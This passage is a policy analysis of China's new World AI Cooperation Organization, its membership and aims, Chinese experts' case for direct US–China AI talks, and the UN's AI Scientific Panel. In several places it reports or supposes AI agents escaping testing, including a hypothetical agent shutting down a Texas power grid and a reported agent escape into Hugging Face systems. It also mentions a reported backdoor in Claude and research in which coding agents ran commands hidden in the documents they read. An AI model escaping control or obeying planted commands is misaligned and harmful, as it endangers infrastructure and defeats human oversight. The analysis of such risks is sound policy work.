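*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body through which former Soviet states coordinate communications policy, says WAICO's aims include wider international cooperation, better access to AI, and safety. The Russian state agency Sputnik gives the same aims and describes the safety aim as promoting AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. Neither these accounts nor those from Xinhua and the ministry mention a duty to test a model before release or to report an accident.

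Xinhua, by contrast, assured governments that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on their development of AI or affect their cooperation with anyone else. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but Xinhua did not name any. The assurance makes sense as a way to attract members, since few governments want to hand control of a promising industry to a new body in Shanghai. It also makes WAICO, at least at the start, a poor place to agree on limits for dangerous systems.

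A government that signs a treaty of this kind normally has to ratify or accept it as well before it is bound to carry it out. China's legislature ratified this one on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to do so, according to Xinhua. Russia followed on 18 November, when it published a decree accepting the agreement. According to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree, which instructs the Russian Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government. Beijing therefore seems to be keeping the official record of who has joined, which the Secretary-General usually does for treaties negotiated at the UN.

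So the headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), published the day after the signing, was a little early. In November Guo was still talking about turning WAICO into a working body, and the state newspaper Economic Daily described its creation as a process under way. Since July, officials have reported more signatures and the two ratifications, which are steps toward establishing the organization rather than work it has done. That isn't unusually slow. The International Organization for Mediation, another body Beijing initiated, opened in Hong Kong in October 2025, almost five months after 33 states signed its convention.

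### Who has joined

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their ambassadors in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37, and by 9 November Guo counted 38 founding members. The table covers the 37 and uses TNW's regional totals for 16 July. Those totals add up to 29 only if China is counted separately from TNW's 12 Asian signatories, so the table adds China.

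| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | 10, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |

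Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers who are also foreign ministers, and Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who runs its ministry of artificial intelligence. Vietnam signed through a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stands in for an ambassador, which may reflect caution in Hanoi or just a vacant post. Accounts differ on who signed for Russia. China's Foreign Ministry named the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin, while *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, named the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev.

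China is the only WAICO member that builds frontier AI. Russian companies such as Yandex and Sber train their own language models, but not at the frontier, and Brazil and Indonesia have large digital economies. Most of the other members named in the table rely heavily on foreign models and chips. A WAICO rule for developers of the strongest models would in practice apply only to Chinese companies. Such a rule could be useful, but Beijing can regulate those companies without an international organization.

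WAICO is better placed to organize the governments that use Chinese models. Dozens of them could jointly ask for test results before allowing a model into their hospitals or ministries, and a Chinese company would find that harder to refuse than a request from Togo alone. This would contribute to safety and would not need American consent, but members would have to press China, which hosts the organization and offers them training.

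The absentees include the United States, Canada, Britain and every member of the European Union. Mexico and Argentina were not among the July signatories either. Many governments came to Shanghai and left without signing. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference that opened the next day, and about 80 took part in its high-level meeting on governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some of the governments that left without signing may only have needed more time for approval at home, as the eight late signatures suggest.

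Accounts of the signing include no explanation from the states that stayed out. Rivalry with Beijing is a more likely reason for Washington's absence than concern about regulation. Washington had argued at a UN meeting a week earlier that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW, but WAICO promises not to impose unnecessary constraints. The presence of Russia and Iran may deter European governments, and WAICO also has less to offer them, since rich countries have little need for its training courses. Despite American objections, Britain, France and Germany were among the 57 founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier. The bank offered them shares and a part in financing large projects.

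### What members want and what they have been offered

Leaders speaking in Shanghai asked mostly for technology and a role in the new organization. Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. He also wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and said AI offered a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. For Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, a regional office would bring some influence as well as jobs. In Russia, Российская газета described the organization's purpose as promoting international cooperation in high technology and preventing digital inequality, which the AI race could worsen. Vesti recalled a more political comment by Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, who had said AI would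 become another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

The prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also spoke, although the official accounts do not name either country as a signatory. Hun Manet of Cambodia announced a draft national AI strategy and new cybersecurity laws. He asked for practical results, such as access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking rather than make them easier. He welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

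Anutin's request, which is about crime, is the closest of these to AI safety. Large fraud operations in Southeast Asia already steal from people in many countries, and a model that writes fluent messages in any language makes their work cheaper. A government facing that problem may reasonably care more about it than about an AI system escaping human control. If WAICO takes on safety work at its members' request, it is more likely to start with fraud than with the extreme risks that concern specialists in Beijing and Washington.

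Xinhua set out three tasks for WAICO on 19 July. The first is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is matching supply with demand, which includes industrial cooperation, open-source software and "AI+", Beijing's term for spreading AI through the rest of the economy. The third is supporting the UN and a fairer system of AI governance. Xi had mentioned governance rules and technological standards in Gyeongju, but Xinhua's list replaces the rules with softer language about dialogue and policy consensus and omits the standards. Beijing may have lowered its aims to win members, or postponed the harder subjects until the organization exists.

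Matching supply with demand probably consists largely of introducing Chinese sellers to foreign buyers. The setting encouraged this, since the Shanghai conference is also a trade fair. It had more than 1,100 companies in 2026, and the city estimated that it led to 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before.

The next table sorts these tasks, along with WAICO's stated aim on safety and the measures that, according to Caixin Global's summary, Xi announced in Shanghai. It leaves out his appeals to other governments because they aren't commitments.

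| Commitment | Made for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 AI training places over five years | China | Development |
| AI application centres with six regional groupings | China | Development |
| MAZU weather warnings for 30 countries | China | Development |
| Training, technical cooperation and joint research | WAICO | Development |
| Wider access to AI technology and services | WAICO | Development |
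| Matching supply with demand, and industrial cooperation | WAICO | Development |
| Shared open-source software | WAICO | Development |
| Better Chinese laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI controllable | China | Safety |
| Promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI | WAICO | Safety |
| Policy dialogue and exchange of good practice | WAICO | Other |
| Support for the UN and its Global Digital Compact | WAICO | Other |

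Seven of the eleven commitments concern development, two concern safety and two concern neither. Splitting or merging a few items could change these counts slightly, but it would be hard to make safety the larger part. Three of the development commitments contain figures that anyone can check in 2031. Of the two on safety, one is a general aim and the other concerns China's own laws, which Beijing could improve without partners.

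The development headings still leave room for some safety work, though China has not promised any. Joint research, for instance, might produce better tests for models in Amharic or Lao, languages in which developers in California or Hangzhou are unlikely to test their models carefully.

### A complement to the UN or a rival

WAICO has "World" in its name, an agenda that overlaps with the UN's and a headquarters in China, which proposed it. This raises the concern that it will draw money and attention away from the UN, or that Beijing will use it to settle matters that belong in a forum with all 193 UN members. Fu Cong and Xue Lan have both denied that WAICO is meant to replace the UN. Xinhua added that it would help carry out the UN's development goals and Global Digital Compact, and explore cooperation with the UN.

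The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, which gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige. His speech the next day was friendly to China. He called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and praised Chinese open-source models as valuable for the world. But he also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Chinese officials can take this as support for their complaint about exclusive clubs. But it equally describes the UN, where nearly every state has a seat, whereas WAICO's 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership.

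Guterres also reminded his hosts that the UN was doing similar work. More than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network on AI capacity building, and he said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. According to Caixin Global's summary, he also called for affordable computing and wider training, much of which WAICO plans to offer too. He went further than WAICO's programme on one point, asking for mutually recognized governance standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability.

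The overlap does little harm to capacity building in principle. Developing countries need far more training and computing power than any single body will provide, and international development banks have long worked in the same countries and sometimes funded the same projects. The practical burden falls on small governments. A ministry with four people who understand AI can't send them to every course and meeting in Shanghai, Geneva and New York, and it will probably choose whichever organization pays for travel. China's money for this is also limited, so giving to WAICO leaves less for the UN's fund.

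Competition over rules would be more serious. If Beijing uses WAICO to settle positions before UN meetings, as Basu expects, that is ordinary diplomacy of the kind the European Union and the G7 routinely practice. China can also fairly point out that WAICO is open to any country, while countries can't simply apply to join the G7. But it would be a problem if members adopted WAICO's technical standards and considered the matter settled, because American and European laboratories would give little weight to a test that a Chinese-led organization designed without them. This is only a possibility so far, since the tasks announced in July don't include writing standards.

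WAICO has done even less about the problem that Li gave as a reason for creating it. Nearly sixteen months after that speech, Economic Daily still described AI governance as badly fragmented and said developing countries had too little say. WAICO, whose members are mostly developing countries, can help give them more say, but it can't do much about fragmentation while the United States and the whole European Union remain outside.

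The claim that WAICO complements the UN would be more convincing if the two had a formal agreement. The International Organization for Migration, which governments founded outside the UN in 1951, became a related organization in 2016 while keeping its own members and budget. A similar agreement could assign most of the training to WAICO and leave common standards to the UN. It would also limit what Beijing could do with an organization that it proposed and hosts, so its willingness to accept such terms would be stronger evidence than its assurances have been. In July, Xinhua left the subject for the future. When Guo listed the next steps in November, he mentioned getting the organization running and practical cooperation with the Global South, but not the UN.

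## Chinese arguments for dealing with Washington directly

The United States, the other main builder of frontier AI, stayed out of WAICO. Several well-placed Chinese experts think Beijing has to settle some matters directly with Washington, however many other governments join. Most of them also support the UN. Their main argument for talking to Washington is that no third government knows what an American system is doing or has the authority to stop it.

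### The two countries that build the systems

On 13 May 2026, the day Donald Trump arrived in Beijing, a research group at the state think tank CICIR published *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), an essay on how China and the United States can coexist. The group writes that the old international order is breaking down and that nothing has replaced it yet. The last two orders took shape after world wars, so everyone has a stake in whether Beijing and Washington get through this transition peacefully.

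The group warns that a loss of control of AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial, information and social crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The group cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly the risk is growing. It claims that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries.

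The two countries' capacity and resources are easy to document. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), a China Daily article, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American institutions and 35 from Chinese ones in 2025. The gap in quality is smaller. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published by CGAIG, the Fudan centre where Cai is deputy director, puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using other tests, found Chinese models about 15 percent behind early in the year and 3 percent behind after a DeepSeek release in September.

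The case for bilateral talks is stronger because Chinese and American AI companies are nearly level. If China's companies trailed by years, its government would have little to disclose and would mostly be asking for favours. As it is, either country could cause an accident, so each needs the other to warn it.

The CICIR claim is weakest on convening power. China gathered 29 states in Shanghai without the United States, and the UN can gather nearly all states without either country's leadership. Joint sponsorship by Beijing and Washington would attract more governments, but that is as much a reason for the two to act together at the UN as to meet elsewhere.

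In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University (2026) makes the more modest claim that no framework for governing technology can be effective without both countries. A UN agreement would meet this condition as long as both joined it, whereas CICIR's version requires everyone else to wait for the two to lead. Sun's claim is much easier to defend, and even Xue Lan, who puts the UN first, accepts something close to its premise.

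Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who founded Sun's centre at Tsinghua, said at a Beijing forum in November 2019 that the two leading countries in AI had significant responsibilities for governing it, and that bad relations between them would limit what humanity could do about new technologies. Henry Kissinger took part in the discussion. She recalls this in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay built around a book on AI that Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, where she also describes the nuclear precedent. Washington and Moscow negotiated for years, arms control and verification followed, and the major powers came to agree that they had to avoid nuclear war at all costs.

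In that history, two governments acted first and a wider consensus came later, which is the order advocates of direct talks want for AI. But Fu does not rely heavily on this precedent. She faults the book for drawing almost entirely on Western experience and paying little attention to developing countries. She also repeats its warning that software, unlike a missile, leaves few physical traces for an inspector to find, so inspection, which made arms control credible, may be the hardest part of the precedent to repeat.

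Chinese and American diplomats already attend the same meetings in New York and Geneva, so the case for separate talks depends on what a larger meeting cannot do. The clearest example is responding to a crisis that lasts a few hours.

### A failure that looks like an attack

Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, has made this argument more often than anyone else in the Chinese debate. Her May 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race* lists the ways an AI system can go wrong without anyone intending it: technical error, hallucination, biased data, or an unforeseen interaction with another system. From outside, any of these can look deliberate. Investigators once had time to work out who was behind an incident and why, but AI systems act so fast that a government may have to respond before it knows. If it already distrusts the other side, it will probably assume the incident was deliberate.

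Suppose an AI agent being tested in Hangzhou escapes and shuts down part of the power grid in Texas. American officials can see that the attack came from China and have to decide whether it is the start of a war over Taiwan. The developer's engineers know it was an accident, but they have no standing to tell the Pentagon, which has no reason to believe them. A Chinese ministry could speak with authority but may not know what happened.

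Xiao's article for the American magazine Foreign Policy, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety researchers hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments hold the power to manage a crisis. She therefore wants each side to name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and to build a fuller crisis mechanism from them later. The contacts would tell each other about major accidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious cyber incidents, failures of critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities.

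A UN body would add little in the first hours after an incident. The Security Council can meet at short notice, but its members would lack the facts and would have to ask the same two governments what had happened. This is the strongest argument for a bilateral channel, because it would hold even if the UN were well run and less focused on development.

However, a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident, so the message is useful only if the recipient has some grounds for believing it. To provide them, Xiao proposes exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises in which officials practise responding to a system failure, and work on shared terms, all of which would take time. She hopes for a minimal level of trust, enough to manage risks while the political quarrel continues.

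Even agreeing on shared terms has taken years. Xiao's centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology. When more than forty participants met in Munich for the fourteenth round in February 2026, they were still clarifying the vocabulary of "loss of control", according to the Tsinghua centre (CISS, 2026). This suggests that direct talks are not automatically quick, though an optimist would say that two delegations can finish such work while the UN's 193 member states might not.

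Xiao's example is a better argument for open software than for a hotline between governments. She cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao thinks this shows why countries need to cooperate when AI fails. But anyone may download an open model, so the Chinese contribution needed no phone call between governments.

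Xiao's list of tit-for-tat measures that could wreck the dialogue includes another episode that fits the argument more closely. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned staff from using Claude. A channel for reporting vulnerabilities might have let the Americans fix or dispute the finding first, and it would have given Beijing a way to raise a security concern without appearing to retaliate.

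### Military limits need the other military

The danger of misreading the other side is greatest where both have weapons ready. Qi Haotian examines this danger level by level in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. On the battlefield, AI speeds up targeting and makes drones more autonomous, and the harm from a mistake may stay local. Across a whole theatre, software that merges intelligence from many sources and recommends strikes can make events move faster than commanders can follow. Qi warns that without working channels for crisis communication, an isolated incident could turn into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

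Better sensors and faster analysis might also let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear missiles before they launch. The weaker side might fire early for fear of losing its missiles, a dilemma strategists call "use it or lose it." Qi's partial solution is for each country to pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made such a pledge, but the United States has always declined to, so the proposal will probably make little progress soon.

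Qi also thinks the problem goes beyond who orders a launch. AI may be used at many earlier stages, such as sorting radar data or ranking threats, so the human who makes the final decision may be approving a faulty program's output. Sun proposes that the two sides break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, look at where AI might be used in each, and agree on which uses neither will accept. He doesn't think they are ready for this yet, and for now he advises them to build on the principles they share rather than rush into substantive military talks.

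The reason to hold these talks bilaterally is that the relevant facts are secret and concern US and Chinese forces specifically. Peru, for example, has a legitimate interest in whether a nuclear war starts, but neither Washington nor Beijing will describe its early-warning software in front of Peruvian delegates, and it is far from certain that they will describe it to each other.

Some Chinese authors who harshly criticize American policy also support such talks. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear arms to preserve its hegemony. They want China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces and promote a global framework for military AI, but they also call on the two countries to look for room to cooperate. Later that year, when the governments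 were not holding AI talks, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, proposed managed competition in basic research, collaboration on studying risks, complementary work in civilian AI, and crisis control in security. Both articles appeared in Chinese journals, so the case for cooperation is also being made to Chinese readers.

### Official talks on narrow subjects

Private experts can prepare such agreements but cannot make them, so Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos on 21 January 2026 for the two governments to resume talks on regulating AI. According to Zhao Huanxin's China Daily report, *Panelists* (2026), he told the panel that AI was a shared challenge rather than a zero-sum contest, and that its advance could threaten humanity's common security. He also wanted exchanges between the two peoples and formal mechanisms at several levels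 of government.

The levels matter because presidents meet a few times a year and do not discuss test results. Graham Allison of Harvard, on the same panel, said that one or two layers of their assistants needed to be in continuous, candid private contact. In China, however, the top leadership has to permit such contact. Xiao says the main obstacles to progress are political, since experts have already discussed many of the technical questions among themselves.

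Xiao calls for official talks to stay narrow. In March 2026 she wrote that the two countries might find it hard to become partners in AI, but shared a duty not to become "joint contributors" to systemic or even existential risk (*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*). By May she was calling sweeping frameworks unrealistic and recommending small steps where interests plainly overlap. Zhao Minghao of Fudan similarly argues for a gradual, pragmatic and "modular" dialogue (*China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, 2026). With separate modules, a quarrel over one subject would presumably not have to stop work on the others.

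Some of these experts' proposals do not need Washington in particular. The table sorts the main proposals by how much would be lost if a wider forum handled them instead.

| Proposal | Made by | Need for direct US–China talks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts and incident notices | Xiao, Cai | High: only the two governments can quickly explain their own systems |
| Red lines for AI in nuclear command | Sun, Cai | High, though other nuclear powers could join later |
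| Exchanges on testing frontier models | Xiao, Cai | Fairly high: most of the strongest models are American or Chinese |
| A voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber operations | Xiao | Moderate: other states have capable cyber forces |
| Compatible labels for AI-made content | Xiao | Moderate: labels work better the more countries use them |
| Work against AI-enabled fraud | Xiao, Cai | Low: governments where the gangs operate matter at least as much |
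| Children's safety, jobs and education | Xiao | Low: each country mostly acts at home |

Xiao would start with misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, where she sees the clearest chance of early results. She expects children's safety and employment to be the least sensitive subjects and a good place to show goodwill. That is sensible diplomacy, but the talks may then begin with subjects that hardly need talks between the two governments. Bilateral talks can drift toward the least embarrassing subjects, just as a large forum can drift from safety toward development because most of its members want development.

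Malfunctions in frontier systems fall between these in difficulty. Xiao sees room for the two sides to move closer on how to evaluate models, what testing to expect before release, and how to classify risks and report incidents. She would give this work to a joint technical group that meets regularly. Without one, the two sides could have to restart the discussion each time relations change.

Her conditions show how vulnerable this route is to political tensions. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and wants researchers to meet online or in third countries so they can speak frankly without fearing trouble over future travel. Events in the summer of 2026 had given her reason to set these conditions. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI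 companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused the Americans of "AI hegemonism".

### How openly they criticize the UN-first policy

Chinese commentators rarely argue explicitly that Beijing's attention to the UN and the Global South has pushed talks with Washington aside, though the argument would be easy to make. Xiao, Sun, Cai, Zhao Hai and Fu Ying do not make it in their essays and remarks on AI. It may appear in a specialist journal or an internal report, but it is not prominent in the public debate. Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), a survey of Chinese commentary from the month of the Beijing summit, summarizes nine articles on relations with the United States and the world order, and none makes this complaint.

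The argument that large forums are too slow is also surprisingly hard to find. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao, 2024), written three weeks after the first US–China talks in Geneva, warns that diplomacy in general, including those talks, may not keep up with AI. It proposes bringing in scientists and company experts, because foreign policy and military people dominated the unofficial meetings. It does not state the further argument that the UN drifts toward development because most of its members want development, though this follows from how the UN works.

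Xiao comes closest to openly criticising her government. She wrote in Foreign Policy that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific aims for the renewed dialogue, which left Washington to shape much of the international narrative and many of the proposed topics. Three days later her centre posted a Chinese translation on its website that softened the criticism slightly. In that version, the United States shapes the narrative and topics only "to a certain extent" (*在一定程度上*).

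Xiao was criticizing Beijing's preparation for the talks, not its work at the UN. China had published a thirteen-item plan for the world but none for dealing with Washington, though she does not make that comparison. She puts at least as much blame on the Americans, who want to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls.

Other criticism is only implied. CICIR's word "only" suggests a small leadership role for the UN, but the group does not say that Beijing has its priorities wrong. Huang Ping, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, goes further, on different grounds. He fears that Chinese AI will end up like the Chinese internet, strong at home and cut off abroad, if China misses a narrowing chance to help write the rules. According to Sinification, he sees the new dialogue with Washington as that chance and wants China to make separate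 offers to the interest groups around Trump. If he is right, a large majority in the General Assembly would not be enough to secure China's place. However, he is much more concerned with markets and industry than with safety.

These experts usually attribute the lapse in official talks to Washington. Fu Ying writes that the US administration has shown little willingness to work with China on international AI governance. In February 2025, after a side event at the Paris AI summit, she complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for collaboration. The state-run People's Daily Online is blunter in *AI for good* (2026), which quotes experts in favour of cooperation with the United States and accuses American institutions, companies and politicians of deliberately putting up barriers to it.

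This is convenient for Beijing, but it may also be what the experts believe. For much of 2025 Washington had little interest in talks about limits, so a Chinese scholar who wanted them did not need to blame the UN. After May 2026 the Chinese government had itself agreed to such talks. The lack of open criticism is therefore poor evidence of hidden dissent, even though dissent is risky in China.

Some of the same scholars also write about both channels. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, who co-wrote the call for military cooperation with Washington, published an article with Jiang Junji in May 2026 on global AI governance with the UN as "main channel", *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*. Its subtitle lists achievements, challenges and China's role. Chinese scholars can evidently discuss the UN's difficulties in public, at least when they start from the official phrase "main channel".

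### Joining the two routes

Most of these experts would use both routes, so the practical disagreement is about how to connect them. In *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (November 2024), Sun and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University identified three problems with the first round of government talks: the subjects became politicized, American technology restrictions crowded out the risks the countries shared, and the two sides wanted different results. They advised clarifying aims beforehand, perhaps in Track 2 meetings, and spending more of the official time on specific scenarios.

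They also recommended building a governance mechanism under the UN, open to all countries, and making more use of unofficial multilateral gatherings such as scholars' forums and technology summits. They wrote that the unofficial gatherings would help the two countries avoid focusing too narrowly on their rivalry. The same reasoning could support official multilateral talks. Chip controls are likely to come up early in bilateral talks, but in a larger meeting other delegations have their own business and may lose patience with a dispute over Nvidia chips.

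By May 2026, Sun was instead proposing to start with a bilateral understanding and widen it. China and the United States would take the Lima principle of human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and promote joint statements on it at the UN. They might also extend it to other strategic weapons that serve as deterrents, once Track 2 experts had worked out which ones to include. Meanwhile, they would develop the principle further between themselves by studying nuclear systems step by step.

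Britain and France would be easy to persuade, because they had already joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia would be harder, as would states that Sun does not mention, such as India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, short missile flight times and a history of crises. But his plan gives each setting suitable work, because the UN can spread a principle while two governments can examine the systems it applies to.

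Outside the military field, Sun proposes that Beijing and Washington develop ways of grading AI risks that more countries could accept, and run joint pilot projects within UN frameworks on subjects such as disaster management and disease forecasting. The grading scheme would do more for safety than the pilot projects, which would mainly show other countries that the two can cooperate. That may have some value when so many governments expect them to fight.

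Cai reaches a similar position through three principles: reciprocity, boundaries and openness. Reciprocity means neither side writes the standards and then inspects the other. China could support compatible evaluation formats, shared vocabulary and exchanges on testing methods, but it could not treat one country's test results as an international standard. It would also refuse intrusive audits of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), training data or core engineering settings.

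That refusal is understandable, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. But it would limit what the two countries could agree on. If Beijing promised that Chinese companies would not release models above some level of danger, American officials could judge compliance only by testing the finished models and watching what the companies did. American companies would surely resist Chinese inspection just as firmly, so any early agreement will have to rest on promises that outsiders can check without seeing the weights.

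On the boundaries of talks, Cai lists cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command as proper subjects. She warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. The two lists conflict over a downloadable model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, because it is both a high-risk subject and an open-source model.

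She answers the charge that two powers are taking over by appealing to openness. She gives roles to the UN and its telecommunications agency, the International Organization for Standardization, the BRICS group of large developing economies and other forums, and says developing countries should help make the rules and share in the benefits. China, the United States and other capable countries would help them with computing power, data, training and templates for complying with rules. She does not say how a rule agreed between Beijing and Washington would reach these forums, or what would happen if they objected.

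### The closed-club objection

Those who put the UN first object to both the membership and the likely terms of a two-power deal. Premier Li Qiang gave the official version of the first objection in Shanghai in July 2025, when he warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to SHIO's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025). China has spent years condemning exclusive groups, so it cannot easily form one with only two members, especially with the country it has accused of leading the others.

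Sun insists that cooperation with Washington is not meant to build a "G2", a world run by two powers. Jia Qingguo of Peking University called talk of a G2 after the May summit overstated, and Da Wei and Zhou Wuhua of Tsinghua prefer a "dual-core multipolar" order, in which two countries matter most but other countries have room to move between them (Sinification summarizes both). Governments in Nairobi or Jakarta might not see a practical difference between such an order and a G2.

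A more scholarly objection concerns the nuclear precedent that Fu and Xiao invoke. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the "trap" of comparing AI with nuclear technology, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and in how it affects security, and that the American–Soviet frame may oversimplify the world and leave out everyone else. The objection has merit, since nuclear weapons in the 1960s, unlike AI models, were not owned by private companies and could not be downloaded. It is weaker against the hotline, which carries over to AI because it met the need of two nervous governments to talk quickly, a need that did not depend on the technology involved.

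In *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (2025), an essay on China's vision for AI governance, Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University present China's approach as favouring consultation over technological confrontation and common security over "unilateral monopoly". They say this answers the Global South's demand for a fair technological order. Nine months earlier, Zhang had co-written Sun's case for improving the talks with Washington. The two positions are consistent, because opposing a monopoly by one power does not rule out bilateral talks.

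The objection about terms has strong evidence, most of it from Bessent. During the May summit he said that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into its models and "roll those out to the world". Researchers at CGAIG read this as a plan to use the dialogue as a blueprint for rules elsewhere. An official in Beijing who feared that bilateral talks would turn American preferences into world standards could cite the American negotiator's own words as evidence. The researchers still conclude that the two countries should keep talking, because both want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals.

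How far the objection applies depends on what the two governments agree on. If Beijing tells Washington that an AI agent has escaped in Hangzhou, Kenya loses nothing and is probably safer. A private understanding about nuclear command software does not take away any other country's vote. The objection is stronger against a rule on which models companies may publish. Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, and the surest way to do that is to stop companies from releasing them for download. Hospitals, universities and small firms in developing countries would then lose the free models they rely on because of a decision their governments had no part in.

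Sun and Cai could reply that other countries can still change a rule that two powers draft. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons pressed for more concessions, and the final text of 1968 committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and protected everyone's right to civilian nuclear energy. But Beijing denounced the treaty as a plot by two superpowers to keep their monopoly, and did not join until 1992.

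## Whether forums without US support can reduce the gravest risks

Beijing can get a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly without Washington's vote. It is less clear whether the UN can make a catastrophe less likely without US support. Xue Lan of Tsinghua expects moral condemnation to put pressure on any country that refuses to implement a UN measure. His colleague Xiao Qian looks instead to the United States and China, which have authority over the companies that build the most capable systems. Which of them is right depends on the risk and on what the UN's new AI bodies can do about it.

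### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/325, which created two bodies for AI, one for scientists and one for governments. The scientists' body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants and the Assembly appointed them, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No country may have more than two members, and China and the United States have two each. All members serve in a personal capacity. They elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

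The Panel must publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and it can add briefs on particular subjects. UN officials do not review or approve its findings, which may help it persuade governments that distrust both American companies and the Chinese state. But the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and it cannot make a company answer questions or hand over a model for testing.

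Its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. The members wrote that the world lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that there is growing evidence of agents violating their instructions. They cited research in which attackers hid commands in the documents and code that AI coding agents read. Widely used agents ran the commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late.

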